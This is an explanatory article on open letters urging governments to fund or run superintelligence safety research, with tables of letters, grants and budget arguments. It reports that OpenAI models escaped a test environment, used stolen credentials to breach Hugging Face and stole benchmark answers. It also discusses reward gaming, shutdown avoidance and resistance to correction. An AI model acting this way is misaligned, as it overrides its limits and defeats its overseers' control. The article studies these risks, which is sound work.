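# Open letters calling for state-backed research into superintelligence, and their role in AI policy

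## Superintelligence, open letters and the main examples

Since 2015, AI researchers and other academics have published a series of open letters about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. Economists, company employees and members of the public have also signed them. Most of the signatories want governments to act. Some ask for public funding for research into the dangers, some for a state-run laboratory, and others for a halt to development until researchers can show that superintelligence is safe. The letters are a page or two at most, and a few are a single sentence.

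### What the terms mean

Superintelligence is an AI system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition follows the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, called in October 2025 for a ban on building such systems. Chess programs have beaten human world champions since 1997, but they can do little else. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) describes a superintelligence as more effective than people in pursuing virtually every goal. It would beat the champion at chess, and also the best lawyer at drafting contracts and the best chemist at designing drugs.

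Journalists sometimes use a stricter definition. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, described superintelligence as a technology that could exceed the intelligence of all of humanity. A system might outperform every person at every task and still fall short of what millions of specialists achieve together, so a ban based on Nolan's definition would take effect later.

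An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. More than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, described one route to it in a paper that the University of Cambridge's Programme on AI Science & Policy released in September 2026. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the paper, people could lose control of AI systems, which at the extreme could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

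AI safety research is research into making AI systems do what people intend, and into detecting and preventing serious harm from them. OpenAI disclosed an example of the problems it deals with in the summer of 2026, after testing two of its models on a cybersecurity benchmark, a set of problems with known answers. Fortune (2026) reported that the models broke out of the closed test environment, found an unknown software flaw that gave them access to the internet, and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they stole the answers to the test. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A safety researcher would want to know why the models took that route to a high score and how to notice the next attempt sooner.

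Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train and test new ones. An AI agent might, for example, think of a change to a training method, write the code, try it on a small model and send the results to a person who only approves the next step. If the improved model then does the same job better and faster, each round of improvement can speed up the next. The rapid rise in capability that could follow is called an intelligence explosion. According to the Cambridge paper, it could compress years of progress into months or less, and one company with expert-level systems could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers.

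### How an open letter differs from other documents

An open letter is a published text addressed to a person, an organization or the public and signed by those who endorse it. A signatory is anyone who signed it, whether or not they helped write it.

The signatures on an open letter usually matter more than its text. The stated purpose of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning from 2023, is partly to "create common knowledge" of how many experts take the gravest risks seriously, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that the others know it too. A researcher who privately worries about extinction, and suspects that colleagues would find the worry odd, can find those colleagues on the list. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave much the same reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In that letter, employees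 of frontier AI companies (those that develop the most capable general models) asked the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development.

Scientists who publish a paper have to supply evidence and answer for it. The Cambridge paper and the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* concern the same danger, automated AI research, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic put their names to both. The paper cites company data and extrapolates from trends, while the text of the letter contains no data and concedes that the speed-up is hard to predict. FLI's letter of January 2015, which Galef (2015) announced in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, is somewhere between the two forms. It came with a document on research priorities, and *AI Magazine* printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with an editor's note that nearly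 7,000 people had signed.

Petitions rely on the number of signers more than on who they are. A current example is Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign led by popular online video creators. Its organisers ask visitors to sign a call for a global slowdown and to give a postal code, so that the signature can go to their own representative. In practice, open letters and petitions overlap. FLI invited both experts and the general public to sign its 2025 statement, and a count of 71,390 signatures included 5,000 from the same petition by the campaign group Ekō.

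In a survey, researchers put the same questions to a chosen group and report every answer, including those that disagree. In June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect employment. *We Must Act Now* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that half expected no net change in jobs, five expected a net loss and three expected net growth. A month later, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a joint statement that AI might transform the economy. The statement is compatible with the survey because it mentions job losses only as a risk, but it doesn't show the three-way split. Readers of an open letter can't tell how many people declined to sign it.

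An assessment report takes longer to produce than an open letter. A panel of experts reviews the published research, including conflicting findings, and states how firmly the evidence supports each conclusion. The best-known examples are the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The equivalent for AI, since 2025, is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. It is a better starting point than the letters for readers who want to know what the evidence supports. The letters are more useful for learning who is worried and what they want done.

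### Four requests to the state

Signatories make four main requests of governments, and they often combine several in one letter.

The mildest request is that governments fund safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research" near the end of a longer list of requests. The 2015 letter had recommended more such research without saying who should pay for it.

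A second group wants the state to run its own laboratory. The government would own the computers, employ the scientists and decide what to publish, whereas under the first request it would only provide funding. Supporters often cite CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states finance jointly.

Other letters ask for a halt. The pause letter asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition until there is public support and a scientific consensus on safety. Unlike a six-month pause, which ends by itself, this ban could last for decades or permanently.

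The last request is for oversight, which covers regulators, audits, the tracking of large computing facilities, and liability for harm. The pause letter asks for all of these. SpaceDaily reported that in September 2025 AI researchers and people working in the industry called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The politicians behind three state AI safety laws also wrote a letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, calling on the leading companies to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing development. Companies also write letters against restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, described one from July 2026 that Microsoft shepherded and 235 companies signed. He read it as an attempt to stop the US government from limiting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

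In a recent letter, mathematicians urged the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, to declare the pace of AI development an emergency, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). The letter fits none of the headings above because the mathematicians were asking a scientific body to make a statement.

### Two meanings of "research into superintelligence"

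"Research into superintelligence" can mean studying the risks of such a system or trying to build one. News reports have already confused the two. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* describes the 2025 statement as a call to prohibit superintelligence "research", but the statement uses the word "development". The difference matters because the first condition for lifting the ban is a broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and scientists can hardly reach that consensus without doing research.

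The letters differ on whether work on more capable AI should continue. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) assumed that it would, and asked for research on safety and social benefit alongside it. Those who signed in 2025 would prohibit building superintelligence but rely on others to study it. A public laboratory could both build and study it. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of the companies building advanced AI, asked for the means to slow down later without asking anyone to stop now.

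The distinction is also hard to make inside a laboratory. Researchers can't study how a highly capable model misbehaves until someone has trained one. Supporters of a public laboratory can use this to argue against an early ban. Supporters of a ban can answer that plenty of safety work is possible on existing models.

Pueyo made a different complaint about the word. He wrote that most research on superintelligence was about aligning a machine's goals with its programmer's, so researchers treated a political problem as a technical one and ignored the economic system around the machine. The economists who organised a statement in July 2026 asked for research on part of what he had found missing.

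### The main letters

The best known of the short texts is the one-sentence extinction statement of 30 May 2023, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, wrote and hosts. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of its release. They included Hinton, Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors at Chinese universities also signed. No leader from Meta did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

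The sentence isn't addressed to anyone and makes no request. Someone who wants a ban can sign it, and so can someone who is building the systems and wants a larger safety budget. This helps explain why the list of signatories is so broad, and it also means the signatures aren't evidence of support for any particular policy.

The open letter "We Must Act Now" came out on 13 July 2026. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists sixteen Nobel laureates among the first signatories. The letter is 88 words long, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the*. Its signatories warned that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and might change the economy more, and much faster, than the Industrial Revolution did.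 They urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it.

Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributed the breadth of agreement to the organisers' keeping the text "tight and vague". John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers were being asked to act before they had any idea what they were doing, and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who signed the statement, replied in effect that companies are already steering AI towards displacing people from meaningful work, and that a change of direction has to come first. Cochrane's objection has some force against the guardrails and institutions, which the statement leaves undefined, but little against the request for research, which is meant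 to provide the understanding he says policymakers lack.

The table leaves out *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) because FLI's list of open letters has no signatory count for it. The declaration is a statement of shared principles endorsed by individuals, trade unions, religious groups and other organisations. The table includes a 2024 letter from the Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior public figures. Each count has a date because signature lists stay open for years. The early figure for the pause letter comes from Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

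| Date | Letter | Organiser | Addressee | Main request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* | FLI | None named | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | 11,251 in 2026, per Future of Life Institute |
| March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | FLI | AI companies, then governments | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | Over 1,800 on 31 March 2023, per Reuters; 31,810 in 2026, per Future of Life Institute |
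| May 2023 | *Statement on AI Risk* | CAIS | None named | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Over 350 on 30 May 2023, per Roose |
| February 2024 | Letter on long-view leadership | The Elders and FLI | World leaders | Action on climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI | 2,672 in 2026, per Future of Life Institute |
| October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | FLI | None named | A ban on development until two conditions hold | Over 15,000 on 22 October 2025, per Future of Life Institute; 134,015 in 2026, per Future of Life Institute |
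| July 2026 | "We Must Act Now" | Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham | Economists, policymakers and technology leaders | Research on the economics of AI, and institutions to steer it | Nearly 2,000 on 15 July 2026, per Axios |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees of frontier AI companies | US government | Support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development | 1,324 on 2 August 2026, per Willison |
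| September 2026 | *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* | Mathematicians in the Royal Society | The Society's president | Declare an AI emergency | Almost 200 on 17 September 2026, per Times Higher Education |

Three of these eight letters appeared within ten weeks in the summer of 2026, and the state of the technology largely explains the hurry. As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them and produce new results in research mathematics. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to figures Stan took from the Cambridge paper. The share of research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects that now take months.

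## The 2015 letter on research priorities and the grants that followed

When FLI published the first of these letters in January 2015, no AI system could carry out a research project, and only a few small institutes studied superintelligence. Pueyo traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. He also cites a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040.

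The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a much wider audience in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. He argued that if people gave the wrong goal to a machine far more capable than themselves, they would find it very hard to correct the machine, because resisting changes and gathering resources would help it pursue almost any goal. That year the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, warned that such AI could end the human race.

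The Future of Life Institute (FLI), less than a year old, then held a private conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015. Musk attended, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the number of participants as 79 and thanks Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, for paying for the whole event. A month later, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), wrote that the conference had produced a set of research priorities.

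### What the signatories said

FLI released the letter on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) puts the number of first signatories at over 70, and about 8,600 people had signed by the end of the year.

In four paragraphs, the signatories argued that AI had begun to work well enough to make money and that even small improvements were now worth large sums, so investment would grow and increase AI's effect on society. Until then, researchers had mostly developed techniques without regard to their purpose. The signatories recommended that the field also study how to make AI "robust and beneficial", so that systems do what people want.

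The 2015 letter is mildly worded. The version that the Future of Life Institute still hosts includes an end to disease and poverty among the possible benefits, but refers to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls". It doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence.

That made the letter easy to sign. The signatories include Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had warned about superintelligence for years, as well as Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman also signed. In 2008–09 they had chaired a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and most of the panelists were sceptical about an intelligence explosion.

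In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) cites this letter and two later FLI letters as evidence of a broad consensus that AI risks deserve resources. That is a fair reading of the 2015 letter if "risks" covers everything from self-driving car crashes to rogue superintelligence. But he also counts Oren Etzioni, another 2015 signatory, among the sceptics about AI risk. People could sign the letter without believing that superintelligence was near, or even possible.

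The signatories asked nothing of governments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the first name on FLI's list, gave one likely reason in an interview with *Science* that year, which Pueyo quotes. He said that, as far as he knew, there was no large movement for regulating AI "because we don't know how to write such regulation." Researchers were less reluctant to call for narrower rules. Later in 2015, over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed another FLI letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

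### The research priorities document

Russell wrote the attached document with Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI had it drafted with help from conference attendees to give examples of the research that the signatories recommended.

The short-term part begins with economics and law. Economists might forecast which jobs machines will take over and in what order, or study whether GDP per head is still a useful measure in a heavily automated economy. One legal question is who pays when a self-driving car crashes. The document suggests that if such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual traffic deaths in the US, manufacturers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. Other topics are privacy and whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law.

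The computer science comes under four headings:

- **Verification** means proving that a system meets its specification. Such a proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Programmers had already done this for a small operating-system kernel, seL4.
- **Validity** concerns what can go wrong in spite of the proof. Either φ is false in the real world, or ψ was the wrong requirement. A robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible can do well by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again.
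- **Security** means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control** means keeping people able to intervene once the system is running, for example when a car hands the wheel back to its driver.

In the long-term part, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark applied the same headings to systems that learn as broadly as people do and outperform them in most cognitive tasks. They didn't claim that such systems were likely, but compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably not burn down. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This is a good argument for spending something, but it doesn't help much in deciding how much, or whether to spend it on AI instead of some other unlikely disaster.

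The hardest verification problem concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Suppose an AI may only adopt a new version of itself if it can prove that the new version is safe. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one has to establish that their conclusions will be true. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent, sufficiently strong formal system can't prove its own consistency. The AI therefore can't show in the obvious way that a successor using the same logic will prove only true things.

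Under validity, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" proposes that AI systems could learn what people value by observing their behaviour, since nobody can write down every human preference. Security includes "containers" to confine systems that might otherwise misbehave. Control includes corrigibility. A corrigible system doesn't try to prevent people from switching it off, even though it has a reason to, because it can't finish its task once it is off.

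The document discusses superintelligence by name only at the very end of the long-term part, in a few sentences and two long quotations, one from the sceptical AAAI panel. Even that panel wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion and estimate how likely it was. But the long-term part takes up a little less than half of the main text, and most of it deals with systems that come close to the definition of superintelligence. Critics called the agenda "anti-AI", a label its authors rejected.

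### The grants

Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants on 15 January, four days after the letter came out. Most of it was for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics and law, according to CSER (2015). In the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he credits the signatories, explaining that leading researchers were saying AI safety was important and that he agreed. But Musk had signed the letter, had just been to the conference and was already an adviser to CSER, so he might well have given the money without the letter.

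The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited proposals a week later. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) excluded work meant to make AI more capable and gave priority to research that would still matter if AI far surpassed its 2015 abilities. Reviewers would rate proposals on "expected positive impact per dollar". FLI (2015) announced in March that about 300 applicants had asked for a total of about $100 million. The reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July FLI named 37 winners, about one applicant in eight.

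The 37 grants listed in FLI's annual report add up to $6.7 million, although FLI has also given totals of $7.1 million and, in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, $6.5 million. Of these grants, 32 were for research projects, with a median of about $130,000 for up to three years. One paid for a research centre and four for conferences and education. The table gives some examples.

| Recipient | Subject | Grant |
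|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A research centre on AI strategy, shared with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Aligning AI with human values | $342,727 |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Detecting when the assumptions behind a learning system fail | $255,160 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Acting cautiously in situations the designers did not foresee | $200,000 |
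| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Seth Baum, Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs | Ways people might build superintelligence, and how to make them safer | $100,000 |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Systems that do what a human overseer would have done | $50,000 |
| Katja Grace, MIRI | AI Impacts, a project on when human-level AI might arrive | $49,310 |

Only Fallenstein's and Baum's project titles contain the word "superintelligence", and the two projects together received about 5% of the money. Several other projects dealt with the subject under different names. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge got $36,750 to build a toy version of the self-rewriting AI and its problem with Gödel's theorem. Bostrom's centre received more than a fifth of the total. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that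 the grant would make his Future of Humanity Institute the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. The institute closed in 2024.

Many of the other grants bought very little. Grace (2015) calculated in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her grant and $8,700 from Bostrom's institute would together pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

None of this was public money. Apart from Musk, the main donor was Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation, which added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy explained that Musk had capped his share of this round at $6 million and wanted it spent at $2 million a year for three years. If FLI had funded any one-year or two-year projects, it couldn't have used all of Musk's money, so Open Philanthropy's grant gave it more freedom to choose projects. Open Philanthropy's staff also listed "counterproductive regulation" as a possible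 risk of work in this field, though they expected the grant to make that less likely.

FLI wanted to fill gaps that public funders had left. It told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for the National Science Foundation (NSF) or DARPA, the main US agencies funding such research. Requests for government funding came in later letters. But at least one grant winner, Moshe Vardi of Rice University, wanted officials to listen. He planned to spend his $69,000 on a one-day summit about AI and work, and chose Washington so that policymakers and the heads of funding agencies would come.

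### What the grants changed

The best evidence on results is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Open Philanthropy had helped to fund the programme it was judging, and FLI's staff read the text before publication, but the update describes the weak points frankly. By then the grant winners had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops.

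Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition and had since joined Open Philanthropy, thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought nine more were promising and would probably not have happened without the programme. Eight other grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He thought these recipients would quite likely have done similar work anyway, and that some of the six projects on policy and strategy might also have happened without the grants. Dewey had little confidence in these judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

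Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some academics would relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it. Small grants on broad subjects make this easy to do, and counting papers can't show whether it has happened.

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was also under-represented among the grants, a gap that looks worse now that all the leading models are built with it. FLI had advised finalists that requests for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this advice put off some strong teams and contributed to the gap. A few winners did work on deep learning, including Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech, who studied how to tell when a deep network is about to be wrong.

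Some of the people involved became prominent. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, sat on the review panel as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and four projects he had argued for in the first round received grants. Christiano helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, in which a model learns to predict which answers people prefer. This resembles his 2015 proposal, in which a system would predict what an overseer would have done. But he had signed the letter as a graduate student, before he received any money from FLI. Dewey and Jacob Steinhardt had signed it too, and Open Philanthropy's grant to FLI helped support Steinhardt's workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2016. All three were interested in the subject before the programme began.

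*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, describes many of its research directions as approaches to the 2015 priorities. This shows that the list remained useful, but some of its topics were older than the letter. MIRI's researchers, for example, were already working on corrigibility, and Fallenstein's grant paid for more of that work.

The clearest sign of the letter's influence on government is a modest one, an NSF invitation in August 2015 for proposals on AI systems that monitor themselves and recognise their own limits. According to Open Philanthropy, an NSF official had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell had argued for wording similar to that of FLI's own call. But NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) states that the invitation was neither a special competition nor a new programme. Applicants competed with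 everyone else for the existing budget. NSF did not start a dedicated AI safety programme until 2023, with Open Philanthropy as a partner.

### The Asilomar Principles

Two years after the Puerto Rico conference, on 5–8 January 2017, FLI brought more than 100 researchers and other thinkers together at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. They drew up 23 principles, which FLI published as an open letter. The signatories were 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people.

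The signatories, who had recommended research questions in 2015, now stated how people ought to behave. They wrote that teams developing AI should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety to compete, and that anyone designing a system that improves itself should follow strict safety and control measures. Another principle is that investment in AI should come with funding for research into its beneficial use. As in 2015, the signatories didn't say who should provide the funding.

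Under the last principle, people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organisation. The signatories set up no body to check whether laboratories followed the principles.

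## What letters ask governments to fund

The pause letter of March 2023 called for public money for research, which the Asilomar signatories had not asked for. Later requests were more specific and included a third of research budgets, international safety funds and tools for slowing down automated AI research. Most of these texts are too short to explain why taxpayers should pay when the AI companies have so much money.

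### Why the state should pay

Safety research produces knowledge that many people can use at once. If one company publishes a way to tell when a model is deceiving its users, every other AI company can adopt it, and people who have never used an AI system are safer too. The company that paid for the work gets only a small part of the benefit, so it will do less of this research than the public would want. Economists use the same argument to justify public money for basic science.

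*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of AI publications that deal with safety at 1–3%. This low figure is consistent with the argument from shared benefits but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows what the right share would be and companies don't publish all their work. Companies also have selfish reasons to do safety research, since customers won't pay for a coding agent that deletes their files. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AI companies would benefit from moving resources into safety and are "massively underinvesting". If he is right, they are making a business mistake, and a subsidy isn't the obvious way to fix it. The argument from shared benefits is strongest for research whose results no company can sell, such as tests that any regulator could apply to any model.

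Public funders also risk speeding up the development they are worried about. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that safety research is hard to tell from capability research (work that makes AI more powerful), and that genuine safety research can advance capability. For example, training from human feedback made models better behaved and much easier to sell.

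Competition makes underinvestment worse. Suppose two companies would each prefer to develop AI slowly if the other did too. If only one slows down, it loses customers to its rival, which builds the dangerous system anyway, so both race. *Pacing the Frontier* describes this pressure and says that countries face it too.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced his company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late September Stan reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. A single company can evidently stop for a while after a bad scare, but it would be much harder to stop for a year without an accident to justify it while competitors continued.

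Research grants don't remove the competitive pressure, because a company with excellent safety research still loses ground if it waits. An agreement that each side can check might, so the argument from competition mainly supports public funding for verification. It also supports a role for governments in hosting the talks, since companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law. Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised this legal problem when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

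Regulators also need experts who don't work for the companies they regulate. Otherwise, an official who wants to know whether a model can help make a biological weapon has to take the developer's word for it. In 2023, Bengio and colleagues doubted that governments could build this expertise quickly. They wanted developers to carry the burden of proof by submitting "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within agreed limits. Governments would still need experts who can find flaws in those arguments.

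Britain has since shown that a state can hire such people. The AI Security Institute, the UK government's research body for advanced AI risks, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its work covered subjects including hacking, chemistry and biology. However, it depends on AI companies to cooperate in giving it access to unreleased models.

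The most practical objection to public funding is that the companies have the models, the computing power and most of the best-paid researchers. A university team with a government grant can't train a frontier model. The objection is serious for research into the newest systems. The Cambridge paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies first use such systems internally, so much of the data that governments need exists only inside the companies.

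Money would buy little of this research without access, but governments can require developers to grant it. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to make frontier developers give outside auditors access from the start of a model's development and let them retrain the model for tests. Chan and colleagues suggest placing auditors inside the companies, and compare them to US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors.

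Much useful research doesn't need a company's newest model. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models lag the best closed ones by only four months, so academics can study systems that were close to the frontier a few months ago. Others can work on chips or on the mathematics of verification. Companies, whatever their resources, shouldn't be the only ones designing the tools that will be used to inspect them.

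### A third of AI research budgets

Bengio and colleagues make the most precise demand for money. In a short consensus paper, not an open letter, they "call on major tech companies and public funders" to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They first released the paper in October 2023, and *Science* published it in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

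They list what the money is for. Some of it would go towards making AI reliably safe:

- overseeing models that are good at producing false but convincing answers
- making models behave predictably in new situations
- understanding what happens inside a model, which researchers can mostly still only test by trial and error
- reducing bias and including the values of the many groups that AI affects
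- preparing for failures that researchers have seen only in theory or in the laboratory, such as a model that disables its own shutdown mechanism

The rest of the funded work would help governments regulate AI and limit the damage if something goes wrong. Researchers would develop better tests of what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. They would also study how such a model would affect society, and build defences against cyberattacks, biological weapons and propaganda. Testing is especially difficult because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one.

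US civilian agencies requested roughly $3 billion for AI research in the 2025 budget. A third of that would be about $1 billion a year, about 150 times what FLI awarded in its 2015 programme.

For a company, the calculation depends on what counts as research. Gan reports that, according to one frontier company's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. So of every $1 billion the company spends on computing, at least $730 million goes to research, model development and internal use. A third of $730 million is about $243 million. The true figure would be somewhat lower if some of the internal use isn't research, but paying the researchers would add to it.

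Gan's economic model gives an idea of how much such a shift would slow capability research. His example company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, so safety gets one eleventh of the research computing power. To raise that to a third, the company would have to move about 13 percentage points to safety. If all of them came from capability research, its share would fall from 50% to about 37%. Gan assumes that the speed of research is proportional to the square root of its computing power. The square root of 36.7/50 is 0.86, so capability research would slow by only about 14%, while safety research would get more than three times as much computing power. If research is more sensitive to computing power than Gan assumes, the slowdown would be larger.

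The company could also take the computing power from its customers. Gan compares how this and cutting capability research would affect customers, who would lose service now in the first case and wait longer for better models in the second. In his main scenario, cutting capability research harms customers less once that research uses more than 64% of the total computing power, because each cut then causes less delay. The company with 73% of its computing outside customer service is above that threshold if nearly all of that 73% goes to capability research. He also finds that extra safety research, done early with computing power taken from customers, could cut the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so these results are useful for comparing policies within the model but don't measure what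 a real safety budget would achieve.

A share of each year's budget is also a much bigger commitment than the best-known company pledge. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. A company whose computing power doubles every year has 16 times as much after four years, so a fifth of the original amount would be 1.25% of the new total. OpenAI dissolved the team in charge of this work in 2024.

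Bengio and colleagues justify the figure of a third by saying it would be comparable to spending on AI capabilities, but they give no calculation for choosing a third over a tenth. If funding were distributed like publications, with 1–3% for safety, funders would have to multiply their safety spending by 11 to 33. The field doesn't have enough experienced researchers to absorb that much money quickly, and the temptation to relabel existing work, which already worried Open Philanthropy in 2017, would be strong. The category is also so broad that a company could count work on bias it would have done anyway. A slower increase with a strict definition would probably improve safety more than an immediate rise to a third.

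Bengio and colleagues also suggest alternatives to grants, such as prizes and advance market commitments. In an advance market commitment, a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes one that meets the specification. Donors have used this method to get vaccines made for poor countries. A government might promise to buy the first chip-monitoring device that independent testers fail to fool. It would then pay only for success, which helps if officials can't judge which research team is most promising.

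### International funds and consciousness research

The argument from shared benefits applies to countries as well as companies. If Britain pays for a breakthrough in safety, other countries get it free, so each government has a reason to wait for another to pay. In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed a way around this at the third International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting, held in Venice. Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and others signed the resulting statement, which described AI safety as a global public good.

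The 2024 Venice statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety called on states, philanthropists and companies to set up Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which should grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. Part of the money would go to methods for checking a developer's test results, and whether its promised safeguards are in place, without exposing its secrets. States might later use the same methods to check on each other. The statement doesn't specify how large the fraction should be or how countries should divide the cost. Joint funding has an advantage over national programmes, because Chinese and American officials are each unlikely to trust a monitoring device that only the other country has designed and tested.

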